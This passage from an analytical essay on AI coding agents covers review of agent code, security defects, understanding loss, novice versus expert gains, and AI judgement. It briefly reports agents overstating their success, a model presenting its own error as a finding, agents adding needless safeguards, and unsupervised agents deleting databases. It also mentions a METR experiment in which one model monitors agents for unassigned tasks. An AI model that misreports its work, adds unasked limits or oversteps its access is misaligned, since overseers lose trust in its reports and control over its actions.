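None of these studies gives a value for d, the share of defects that a reviewer finds. The closest evidence is the experiment that Long and colleagues cite, in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code from an agent despite a warning. That would put d at 0.44 for one kind of defect, close to the middle row of the table. The experiment on code complexity shows that d falls as code gets harder to follow, but its published summary does not include the size of the drop.

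People may also misjudge the security of code they write with AI. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The assistant predated ChatGPT, and newer models write safer code, but the mistaken confidence could persist because readable code is equally reassuring whether or not it is secure.

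Telling people where code came from might help them check it, but the evidence is mixed. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code in a laboratory. Those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better. The experiment with 385 participants found no effect from labels, but it only asked people to accept or reject code, which may give them less opportunity to act on a warning than a repair task does.

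Baumann and colleagues collected coding-agent sessions from real projects and compared the code that agents wrote with the code that users then committed. About 59% of the agents' code survived. Users left roughly 30% out of their commits, and the agents had replaced most of the rest. The survival rate was 65% in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, compared with 56% in sessions where both the person and the agent contributed. The higher figure could mean that those agents did better work or that their users looked less closely.

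Discarded code is evidence that people exercise judgement. It doesn't always mean the code was bad, since a developer may ask for a draft just to see what it looks like. The true survival rate is probably lower than the reported one, because the tool saves a session only with a commit, and sessions that fail completely often leave no record. The survival rate seems to be rising. It was 44% in the first version of the data, in April 2026, which is the figure Narayanan and Kapoor quote. By September the collection had more than tripled and included a wider range of projects and agents, so better models are only one possible reason for the increase.

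Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, before and after each commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for commits with mixed authorship and 0.12 for those written by people alone. The researchers call the first group vibe coding, but they define it by who wrote the lines, so some of those users may have read every line. Users in that group objected to the agent's work about as often as other users did.

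The fourfold gap between agents and people is weaker evidence than it looks. One rule, about a setting in files that automate builds, produced a third of the findings. The overall rate of 0.13 is also so close to the human rate that the agents' commits can make up only a few per cent of the lines, even though they come from 41% of sessions. The other commits must therefore be much larger, and they may well include copied libraries or data files, which would lower the human rate per line without anyone having written safer code. In the April data, the ratio was nine to one. Agents probably do introduce more insecure patterns that users fail to catch, but we can't tell from these data how many more.

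Agents don't always report their own work accurately. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their data that found agents overstating their success in 1.8% of sessions. This is rare enough that users may stop expecting it, but someone who runs 20 sessions a day would encounter it about every three days.

### Losing the mental model

Developers can be responsible for correct code that they cannot explain. Some writers call this cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, the future work that a team takes on by choosing a quick solution. The team saves time at first by not working to understand the code, but has more work to do when the code needs to change. Rahman and colleagues use a similar term, understanding and ownership debt, for the long-term risk to maintenance when nobody can vouch for a generated change.

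*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, reports the best experiment on how well people understand code they produce with AI. The team gave 69 people (47 students, 14 professional developers and eight researchers) two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes each, one with AI tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot and one without. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the code the participant had just produced, and the team graded the answers.

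Participants completed far more of the task with AI, a median of 84% compared with 35% without it. They understood the result slightly less well, with a median of 87.5% of answers correct compared with 100%. After adjusting for factors such as experience, the task and the length of the code, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 11). Participants also took longer to answer with AI, a median of 14 minutes compared with 11.

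The loss varied widely between tasks, although the average of 6 points seems small beside output that more than doubled. Undergraduates lost almost nothing, perhaps because their tasks left few design choices to explain. Twelve master's students each wrote one set of tests from scratch and repaired another, using AI for only one of the two. AI helped most with writing tests from scratch, and on that task the average score was 55% for students who used AI and 93% for those who did not. The groups were too small for the exact gap to be reliable, but it suggests that people understand the work least on tasks where AI does the most.

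The experiment allowed completion and chat tools, so participants had to move code into the project and make it fit. Someone who delegates the whole job to an agent has fewer chances to learn how the code works, and could lose more understanding as a result. Participants also answered the questions immediately after the task. Six months later, the gap between the groups may have closed because both have forgotten the code, or widened because those who wrote it themselves remember it more easily.

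In the delegation model, repairs and missed defects both take up more time when the engineer has lost their mental model of the code. Suppose that a repair takes 60 minutes instead of 30, because the engineer first has to learn how the code works, and that a missed defect adds 600 minutes instead of 400. The total for a reviewer who finds 90% of defects rises from 50 minutes to 64, which is still well below the 120 minutes it would take to write the code. For a reviewer who finds 40%, it rises from 106 minutes to 145, so delegating now takes longer than writing the code. A weak mental model would probably also lower d, the share of defects the reviewer finds, on the next change, because the reviewer needs that model to trace the change's effects.

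Some programs don't need an owner who understands them, such as a script that can be thrown away after it moves one batch of files. Most engineers also already depend on libraries they have never read, but those libraries usually have maintainers who understand them. When an agent writes code for one company, there may be no one who understands it.

### Whether tests can replace reading

Many engineers doubt that people should keep reading AI-written code line by line. *3,100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a paper by Agarwal, Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, who analysed 3,100 practitioner opinions and found sharp disagreement over whether human review is still necessary. They conclude that coding agents can make software better or worse, depending on how a team reviews the agents' work.

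The case for giving up line-by-line reading is strong. Reading is slow, it works worst on complex code, and no one can keep up with several agents. Automatic tests run in seconds and aren't affected by fatigue. Semgrep found the insecure patterns in Baumann and colleagues' data without anyone reading the code, so those projects could have run it before each commit. In the delegation model, if tests find 80% of defects and take ten minutes of the engineer's time, the total is 46 minutes. That is slightly better than the 50 minutes for an expert who spends 25 minutes reading and finds 90%.

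The result reverses if a missed defect adds 4,000 minutes of work. The total is then 262 minutes with tests and 158 with expert reading, and neither is faster than writing the code oneself. If tests and reading miss different defects, using both finds 98% of defects and reduces the total to 73 minutes. But if the agent wrote the tests and the reviewer relies on them to decide where to look, the two may well miss the same defects.

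An AI agent differs from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the machine, though supporters of testing sometimes compare the two. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, but a compiler follows fixed rules and starts from source code that states exactly what the program should do. An agent starts from a request that leaves things out, as the shop's first request for reminder emails did, and fills the gaps itself. Tests can still replace reading where something other than the code defines the right answer. If an agent rewrites a slow function to make it faster, for instance, a computer can compare the old and new versions on a million inputs, and a person who also reads the code will rarely add much.

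For new features, someone has to think of the cases worth testing. This shifts the work from reading code to deciding what it should do, which depends more on domain expertise and less on knowing a programming language. The same is true if AI reviewers or machine-checked proofs take over more of the checking, since a person still has to decide what counts as correct. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that teams might one day ship critical software without fully testing and understanding it, but in June 2026 they considered AI far too unreliable for that.

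Tests also do little to restore a lost mental model. They can show that the shop has stopped sending reminders, but not that the hourly price refresh is the cause. An engineer can ask an agent to explain the code. In Baumann and colleagues' data, understanding existing code was the most common specific request, at 18% of prompts. Rebuilding a mental model when it is needed could take less work than maintaining one for every part of a system. But explanations can make people rely more on AI whether or not it is right, according to the experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*. An engineer therefore has to check the explanation too, for example by using it to predict what a small change will do and then making the change.

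## Whether AI helps novices or experts more

AI tools could narrow or widen the gap between novice and expert engineers. The levelling hypothesis is that AI supplies what novices lack, such as syntax and common patterns, so the gap shrinks. This would make junior engineers better value for employers. The amplifying hypothesis is that experts are better at directing AI and checking its work, so the gap grows. Senior engineers would then be worth more to employers.

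The levelling hypothesis draws heavily on research outside programming. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,000 customer service agents at a software company. AI assistance raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% but did very little for the most experienced, according to the research institute Brookings.

### How one model can give either result

The delegation model can produce both patterns. Suppose a task takes a novice 240 minutes without AI and an expert 60. As before, generating and checking the code takes 30 minutes, a repair takes 30 and a missed defect adds 400. The expert finds 90% of defects and the novice finds 20%. The remaining question is how often the agent's code has a defect. These values are invented too:

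| Chance of a defect | Novice's time with AI | Expert's time with AI | Novice's time ÷ expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for both | 128 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 50% for the novice, 10% for the expert | 193 | 37 | 5.3 |

Without AI, the novice takes four times as long as the expert. If the agent fails equally often for both, the novice takes only 2.6 times as long, because the novice had far more time to save. If the agent does better work for someone who directs it well, the novice takes 5.3 times as long. Whether AI helps novices or experts more therefore depends on how much the user affects the agent's success, which probably varies by task.

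Studies also define experience differently. It can mean years of programming, time at one company, years on GitHub or knowledge of a particular codebase, and a person can have a lot of one and little of another.

### Early trials with code completion

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the first well-known experiment on GitHub Copilot. In May and June 2022, the researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot, which was then a code-completion tool. Participants could see the 12 tests their program had to pass, and they earned more for finishing sooner. The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

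Less experienced programmers appeared to gain more. Programmers saved about eight fewer minutes for each additional year of experience, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). It also came from an analysis of eight characteristics in only 70 people, so it is weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

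*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it only completed code. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of pull requests per week by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Including a fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned after a layoff affected 42% of the participants, lowers the estimate to 21%.

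Only Microsoft provided data on experience. The table shows the estimated effect of using Copilot on three measures of output there. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a working program.

| Microsoft developers | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | +39% | +27% | +35% |
| Longer time at the company | +13% | +8% | +9% |
| Junior level | +40% | +21% | +29% |
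| Senior level | +7% | +16% | +13% |

Every comparison favours the less experienced group, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Newer employees were also more likely to try Copilot (82% compared with 72%) and to keep using it. However, the cutoff between newer and longer-serving employees was somewhere between two and four years at the company, and a recent hire might have programmed elsewhere for decades. The Microsoft results therefore suggest that AI helps novices more, but do not establish it.

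### Slower with AI but convinced of the opposite

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) tested experts on code they knew well. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed for an average of five years to open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed 246 real tasks, typically about two hours long, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with chat and an early agent, and used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

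Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and showing no visible activity. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations for the lost time as suggestive, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

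This trial included no novices, so it can't establish whether experts gain less from AI than novices do, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. Someone new to the same projects might have gained from AI or lost even more time by accepting bad suggestions.

### Why self-reported gains are unreliable

Developers in METR's trial predicted reasonably well how long their tasks would take. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is much harder to notice because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. They could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to be unhelpful, so judging its value more accurately would have helped them avoid some of the slowdown.

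Self-reports can also be too low. The programmers in Peng and colleagues' experiment estimated, on average, that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. Programmers in the control group, who had seen only a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate. METR's developers likewise gave nearly the same estimate before and after the study. In both trials, using the tool seems to have done little to correct people's expectations.

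No fixed correction can therefore convert a self-reported gain into an estimate of the real one. Most engineers in Vella and Blincoe's surveys report higher productivity, which is good evidence of how they feel about AI but doesn't show how much faster they work. Surveys are even less useful for comparing novices with experts. If novices overestimate their gains more than experts do, for example because they miss more defects, a survey will show levelling even where none exists.

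METR still runs surveys, though in a May note on one of them, METR (2026) calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, flawed mainly because people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions. In that survey, METR asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced, since an engineer may use AI to do work that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

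### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wider use. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

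Both intervals include no effect, but selection is the bigger problem. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of an hour each, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves this developer 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

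Cutting developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection bias worse. Developers also had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR believes developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

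Task selection may have affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described leaving out large, open-ended tasks and those that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore apply to a narrower range of work than those developers usually did.

A reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated time savings of 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer. The higher estimates rely on assumptions chosen to show how large selection effects might be. The developers were all fairly experienced, so this variation is among experts, but it is a reminder that a group's average gain can hide large differences within the group.

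### Studies in which experience helped

In 2025, Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used data from Cursor to study coding agents and higher-order thinking. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership summarises the results in *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Organisations merged 39% more code changes per week after Cursor made its agent the default, compared with organisations that did not yet use Cursor. The number of changes they later reversed did not rise significantly over six months. This comparison involved only 24 organisations with access and eight without.

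In a larger set of developers, those with more work experience accepted the agent's code more often, by 6% for each additional 6.6 years. With the same increase in experience, they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to plan before asking for code and slightly less likely to ask the agent to explain code. With code completion, however, Sarkar found that less experienced developers accepted more suggestions. Sarkar interprets this to mean that agents help people who can say clearly what they want, whereas completion helps people who are already partway through writing it.

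The planning result fits this interpretation, but acceptance is a poor measure of benefit. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, which probably doesn't mean that designers are better at directing or checking code. They may have asked for simpler things or overlooked more faults. Experienced developers could also accept more code because they have learned which tasks to give an agent, which is a different skill from specifying a task well.

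For *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. The newest GitHub users relied on it for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%.

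Daniotti and colleagues estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each US developer's work across quarters. Moving from no AI use to the average of 29% was associated with a 3.6% increase in commits. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers, who used AI more, had no statistically significant gain. Senior developers also accounted for almost all of the increase in experiments with new software libraries. Nearly all of the work studied was done before coding agents were common, so the results mostly reflect code completion and chat.

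This is the clearest evidence that AI helps experts more, but Daniotti and colleagues did not assign AI use at random. Developers may use more AI in the same quarters in which they start new projects, when they would have made more commits anyway. Classifier errors also make the estimated gains too small, and if the classifier misjudges beginners' code more often, their gains will be understated most. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers spot the AI's mistakes faster, which is plausible given the research on code review but cannot be tested with commit counts.

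### What could reconcile the results

The type of tool may affect whether novices or experts benefit more, but it cannot account for all the results. A popular explanation is that code completion helps novices and agents help experts. The online guide *Who the Agent Rewards* argues that the best predictor of who benefits is whether a tool makes suggestions to accept or reject, or takes actions that someone then has to check. The Microsoft trial and Sarkar's results fit this pattern, as do the Claude Code sessions in which users with more expertise succeeded more often. But Daniotti and colleagues found that only senior developers gained in the years of completion and chat. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, prior knowledge seemed to matter less with an agent than with a chatbot, which suggests that agents may narrow the gap between novices and experts.

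Demirer and colleagues found another apparent exception, in which supervised agents raised commits by a larger percentage among the least active developers than among the most active. But the least active developers aren't necessarily inexperienced, since an expert whose employer keeps its code private may rarely publish any. Percentages can also exaggerate how much the gap between developers narrows. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 3.2 and another from 20 to 32, the first has the larger percentage gain, but the gap between them grows from 19 commits a week to 28.8.

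Differences in the task explain more of the disagreement between these studies. Peng and colleagues gave programmers written instructions and visible tests, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' study worked from a finished specification, so AI could supply most of what a novice lacked. Microsoft's developers probably fell in between, because managers and colleagues help newer staff choose and define their work. The open-source developers in Daniotti and colleagues' data more often had to decide what to build. On this account, AI narrows the gap between novices and experts when the right answer is clear in advance and widens it when the user has to work out what the answer should be.

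If that is right, experts' advantage should grow as people give agents harder work, which they seem to be doing. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a follow-up by Cursor and Sarkar at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. Highly complex requests grew by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Requests about architecture grew by 52%, and those about the appearance of web pages by 15%. The figures come from Cursor, which sells the tool, and they show a change in the work but not who benefits, because they do not compare novices with experts.

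Knowing a codebase seems to have two opposing effects. It leaves AI with less to add, which would explain why METR's developers lost the most time on familiar tasks and why newer Microsoft employees may have gained more. But it also helps a developer give an agent the context it needs. In METR's second trial, returning developers appeared to save more time than new ones, although the new group's projects were more varied and included smaller, less mature ones. The difference could easily be chance, and selection may have distorted it, but it gives some reason to doubt that experts on large, mature projects will always gain least, especially as agents get better at finding context themselves.

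The other major difference is whether a study counts the time spent dealing with defects. In the second row of the delegation table, where the novice gets worse code from the agent, the novice saves 20% and the expert 39% when that time is counted. If measurement stops before anyone discovers the missed defects, the novice appears to save 86% and the expert 45%, which looks like strong levelling.

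Most of these studies measure time or output, so their results could contain this error. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found that reviewers approved a larger share of changes after developers adopted Copilot, which is evidence against a general fall in quality. At Accenture, however, the share of successful builds fell by 17%. Evidence from more recent tools is less reassuring. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that after open-source projects adopted coding agents, warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 18% and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 39%. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. Neither result is broken down by experience. But the earlier research on open-source projects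 with Copilot showed that experienced engineers do much of the reviewing, so some of novices' apparent gains may be work that has moved to experts.

After students finished the first version of their programs, Balepur and colleagues had them extend it without an agent. Those who had built the first version with an agent were no better prepared for the extension, despite their head start. Students who pasted in the requirements or accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code less well. The agent narrowed the gap in what students could produce only while they were using it.

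## Whether AI can take over the judging as well

Experts' advantage over novices will last only while people are better than AI at deciding what software should do and whether it is good enough. Many in the industry expect people to stay ahead. Laycock (2026), in *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, argues that engineering judgement is now the scarce part of the work, because someone has to know whether software that works today is safe to depend on. Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a team that designs a specification by day, lets agents work overnight and reviews the results the next morning. People on the team still make the trade-offs. But Thoughtworks sells engineering expertise, and the example doesn't show whether agents could make those trade-offs too.

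### A boundary that keeps moving

AI can do more and more programming tasks. In *You have to beat the models at something*, Goedecke (2026), who writes about software engineering, notes that models couldn't make working changes to large codebases at the start of the year but could by August. Goedecke therefore doubts that engineers can stay ahead for long by moving into specialities such as graphics code or high-performance drivers.

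AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up around 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* predicts that within five years some models will complete half of the month-long tasks with a reliable way to recognise a right answer. It adds that correctness is often ambiguous in real software work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks in their November essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*.

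AI can improve at open-ended tasks even while it improves faster at verifiable ones. Kinniment and colleagues found progress on hard-to-score tasks too. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

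The tasks AI can and can't do also don't divide neatly into checking and building. Udinmwen reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed most of the complex coding tasks. Trouble in a training run probably shows up in its measurements, which would make it easier to recognise than a good design. Progress on real work may also be slower than benchmarks suggest. Naam calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from benchmark trends.

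Judgement is hard to train by trial and reward, because no test settles the answer. But some decisions need judgement only because measuring the results would cost too much. The manager of the online shop has to guess whether a reminder email should go out after 24 hours or 48. If an agent can build both versions cheaply, the shop can assign customers to them at random and count the sales, and the agent could then make the choice itself. If people stop calling that choice judgement, the claim that judgement will stay human becomes true by definition and doesn't help an engineer plan a career. An experiment like this is much harder to run on the structure of a large system, because the problems caused by a bad choice may take years to appear and few companies would build the system twice.

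### What AI reviewers overlook

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers already cover more pull requests than people do. How much human judgement AI reviewers can replace depends on which faults they find.

Goedecke rarely sees agents make simple logical mistakes any more, but often sees errors of ignorance and paranoia. An ignorant agent rewrites something that already exists elsewhere in the codebase, or makes a change in the wrong system. A paranoid agent guards against risks that don't matter, for example by designing a complicated way to keep data up to date when nobody would mind if it were ten milliseconds old. A capable engineer new to the company might do the same.

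Goedecke argues that a second agent is unlikely to catch these errors. If it uses the same model, it will make the same assumptions, and a different model will still lack the same knowledge of the system. Training also encourages models to find something to criticise, so a writing agent and a reviewing agent can keep adding needless safeguards. An engineer who knows the system has to be willing to tell a persuasive agent that a simpler design will do. Goedecke writes from experience and gives no counts, but describes a weakness that a reviewer's overall detection rate can hide.

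An invented example shows how AI could make software more reliable while the remaining faults increasingly need someone who knows the system. Suppose agents' code contains 80 logical errors and 20 errors of ignorance, and an AI reviewer finds 90% of the logical errors and 10% of the others, or 74 of the 100. A better model then writes the code and makes only 10 logical errors, but still 20 of ignorance. The same reviewer now finds 11 of 30, so its detection rate falls from 74% to 37% even though it is just as good at finding each kind of error. The number of missed errors falls from 26 to 19, and 18 of those 19 are errors of ignorance.

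An AI reviewer's accuracy can also depend on how strong it is relative to the agent it reviews. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports this result from an experiment in which one model reviewed agents' actions and flagged any agent that was pursuing a task other than its assigned one. A company that uses the best available model to write its code has no stronger model to review that code. The experiment tested detection of unauthorised behaviour, so it may not predict how well AI finds ordinary bugs.

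Passing automated tests is not enough either. A March note linked in the same METR report found that many AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, would not be merged into the projects.

### What machine-checked proofs can replace

A machine-checked proof can remove the need for some human review. It shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. For the shop, an agent could prove that `should_email` never approves a customer who has refused marketing, while tests could only show this for the customers someone thought to try.

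Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Where these proofs apply, they are stronger evidence than an engineer's opinion from reading the code.

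Such proofs can be narrow, however. One set shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not show that the library gives the right answers, or what happens with larger inputs. Almost everyone wants software without memory errors, so an agent can aim for that without knowing anything about the business.

A proof about reminder emails would need someone to state what the shop wants. An agent could prove that `should_email` returns true when `last_changed` is at least 24 hours old and the other conditions hold. The proof would be correct, but the hourly price refresh would still update `last_changed` and stop every reminder. An agent could also draft the specification, but somebody would then have to decide whether it described what the shop needed.

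### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for human work. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if an employee had submitted it.

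The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person checking only the calculations might have missed this mistake, because it was in how GPT-6 Astra interpreted the results.

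*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Models also preferred their own output to better human work. An automated code reviewer with the same bias might approve weak AI-written code and try to change good human-written code.

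This is strong evidence that current models need supervision on such work, but weaker evidence that they will continue to need it, partly because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops such tasks will keep showing that AI fails at the remaining ones, even as they become a smaller part of the job.

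Average scores can also be a poor guide to how close a model is to doing a whole task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance rises from 82% to 95%, the share of attempts that meet all ten rises from 14% to 60%. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and the remaining ones may be the hardest, so progress could be slower than this example suggests. But a fairly small improvement in the average score could also take AI from needing correction on most attempts to needing it on fewer than half.

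### Ability, local knowledge and accountability

A task can stay with people because models cannot do it, because models lack local knowledge, or because someone has to be accountable for the result. People often conflate these reasons when they argue about judgement, although better models affect each one differently.

As models improve, the argument that people judge better than AI weakens almost by definition, though progress may be slow where success is hard to score. For this reason, Goedecke thinks technical communication could stay human longer than coding. A computer can't grade writing the way it grades a program, and human raters tend to reward impressive single paragraphs. Goedecke also thinks newer models write worse than some older ones. Explaining to a shop manager why the reminders stopped may therefore remain useful work, at least until AI companies find a better way to train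 models to write.

A model that reasons perfectly might still lack local knowledge, such as the fact that the shop refreshes its prices every hour or that its customers complain about weekend emails. Better models could search the codebase more thoroughly and ask better questions, but Goedecke expects agents to keep making errors of ignorance until they can learn continuously from their work or take in vastly more information at once. Companies can write down what their staff know, but people often don't record the reasons for a decision, and sometimes nobody knows the relevant fact until a customer complains. An engineer whose value comes from local knowledge is safer where that knowledge changes often or is hard to write down. That engineer may lose much of that value by moving to another company.

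Accountability does not depend directly on what models can do. If the shop emails people who refused marketing, the shop has to answer for it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Narayanan and Kapoor expect law and social norms to keep people accountable, and think liability laws and industry-specific rules already do much of this. They think software engineers will come to resemble crane operators, who control machines that do the heavy lifting.

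Critics of this view say that paying people to stay in control will cost too much. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting companies' databases attract attention because such carelessness is unusual. That is plausible, but news coverage is a poor measure of how often such failures happen, since most companies have good reason not to disclose them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work a critical gap.

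Accountability also guarantees less human judgement than it seems to, because the law can make a company pay for a mistake without requiring anyone to read the code. The company might rely on tests and insurance instead, especially once defects become so rare that human checking costs more than it saves. Even if a rule required a person to approve every change, reviewers could do so without comment, as in many of the approvals that He and colleagues observed. To preserve the demand for judgement, rules would have to require evidence of a real review, or penalties would have to be large enough to make careful checking worthwhile.

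### Whether human decisions move upward

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the moving boundary by arguing that people will move to higher-level decisions once AI can make the lower-level ones for every competitor. If agents can decide how to store the shop's orders, people will concentrate on which products to sell or which customers to serve. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps growing more complex.

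They point out that US labour statistics have separated programmers, who mainly carry out designs, from software engineers for more than 20 years. Programming has shrunk over that time and pays much less than software engineering. This fits their account, but most of the evidence comes from a period when people could move into higher-level work because tools could not make the decisions it required.

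The argument about competition has a gap too. If every shop can use the same AI to set its prices, pricing well no longer gives any shop an advantage. But the advantage might move to the shop with the most customers, the best data or the most money to spend on AI, none of which depends on better human decisions. More complex software doesn't necessarily need more human decisions either, and people may find it harder to make good ones about it.

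Even if decisions move upward, there may be fewer of them for people to make. Suppose that one decision about a product leads to five about its features, each of those to five about design, and each of those to five about code. That makes 156 decisions. If agents take over design and code, people make only six, and would have to start 26 times as many products to make as many decisions as before. But if a decision at each level takes five times as long as one at the level below, all four levels take the same total time, and twice as many products would keep people as busy as before. The outlook for engineers therefore depends partly on whether the higher decisions take that much longer, and on whether engineers are the right people to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that today's engineers may not be the ones who adapt best.

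To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to list the decisions before seeing which ones AI takes over. A fall in the share of decisions that people make would not refute it, since the remaining decisions could matter more. Researchers could test it better by recording the cases where a person wants to overrule an agent, then choosing at random whose decision to follow. If following the person led to no better results, even on decisions about which products to build, human judgement would no longer be adding value to the highest-level decisions. That result would have to hold in many companies and over long enough to see the consequences. It would also count against the claim if companies that left such decisions to AI did as well as similar companies that didn't.

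Agents already do much of the work at AI companies. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy its systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but it doesn't show that the agents would have made worse choices.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress in AI capabilities at Anthropic has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. The assessment, cited in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

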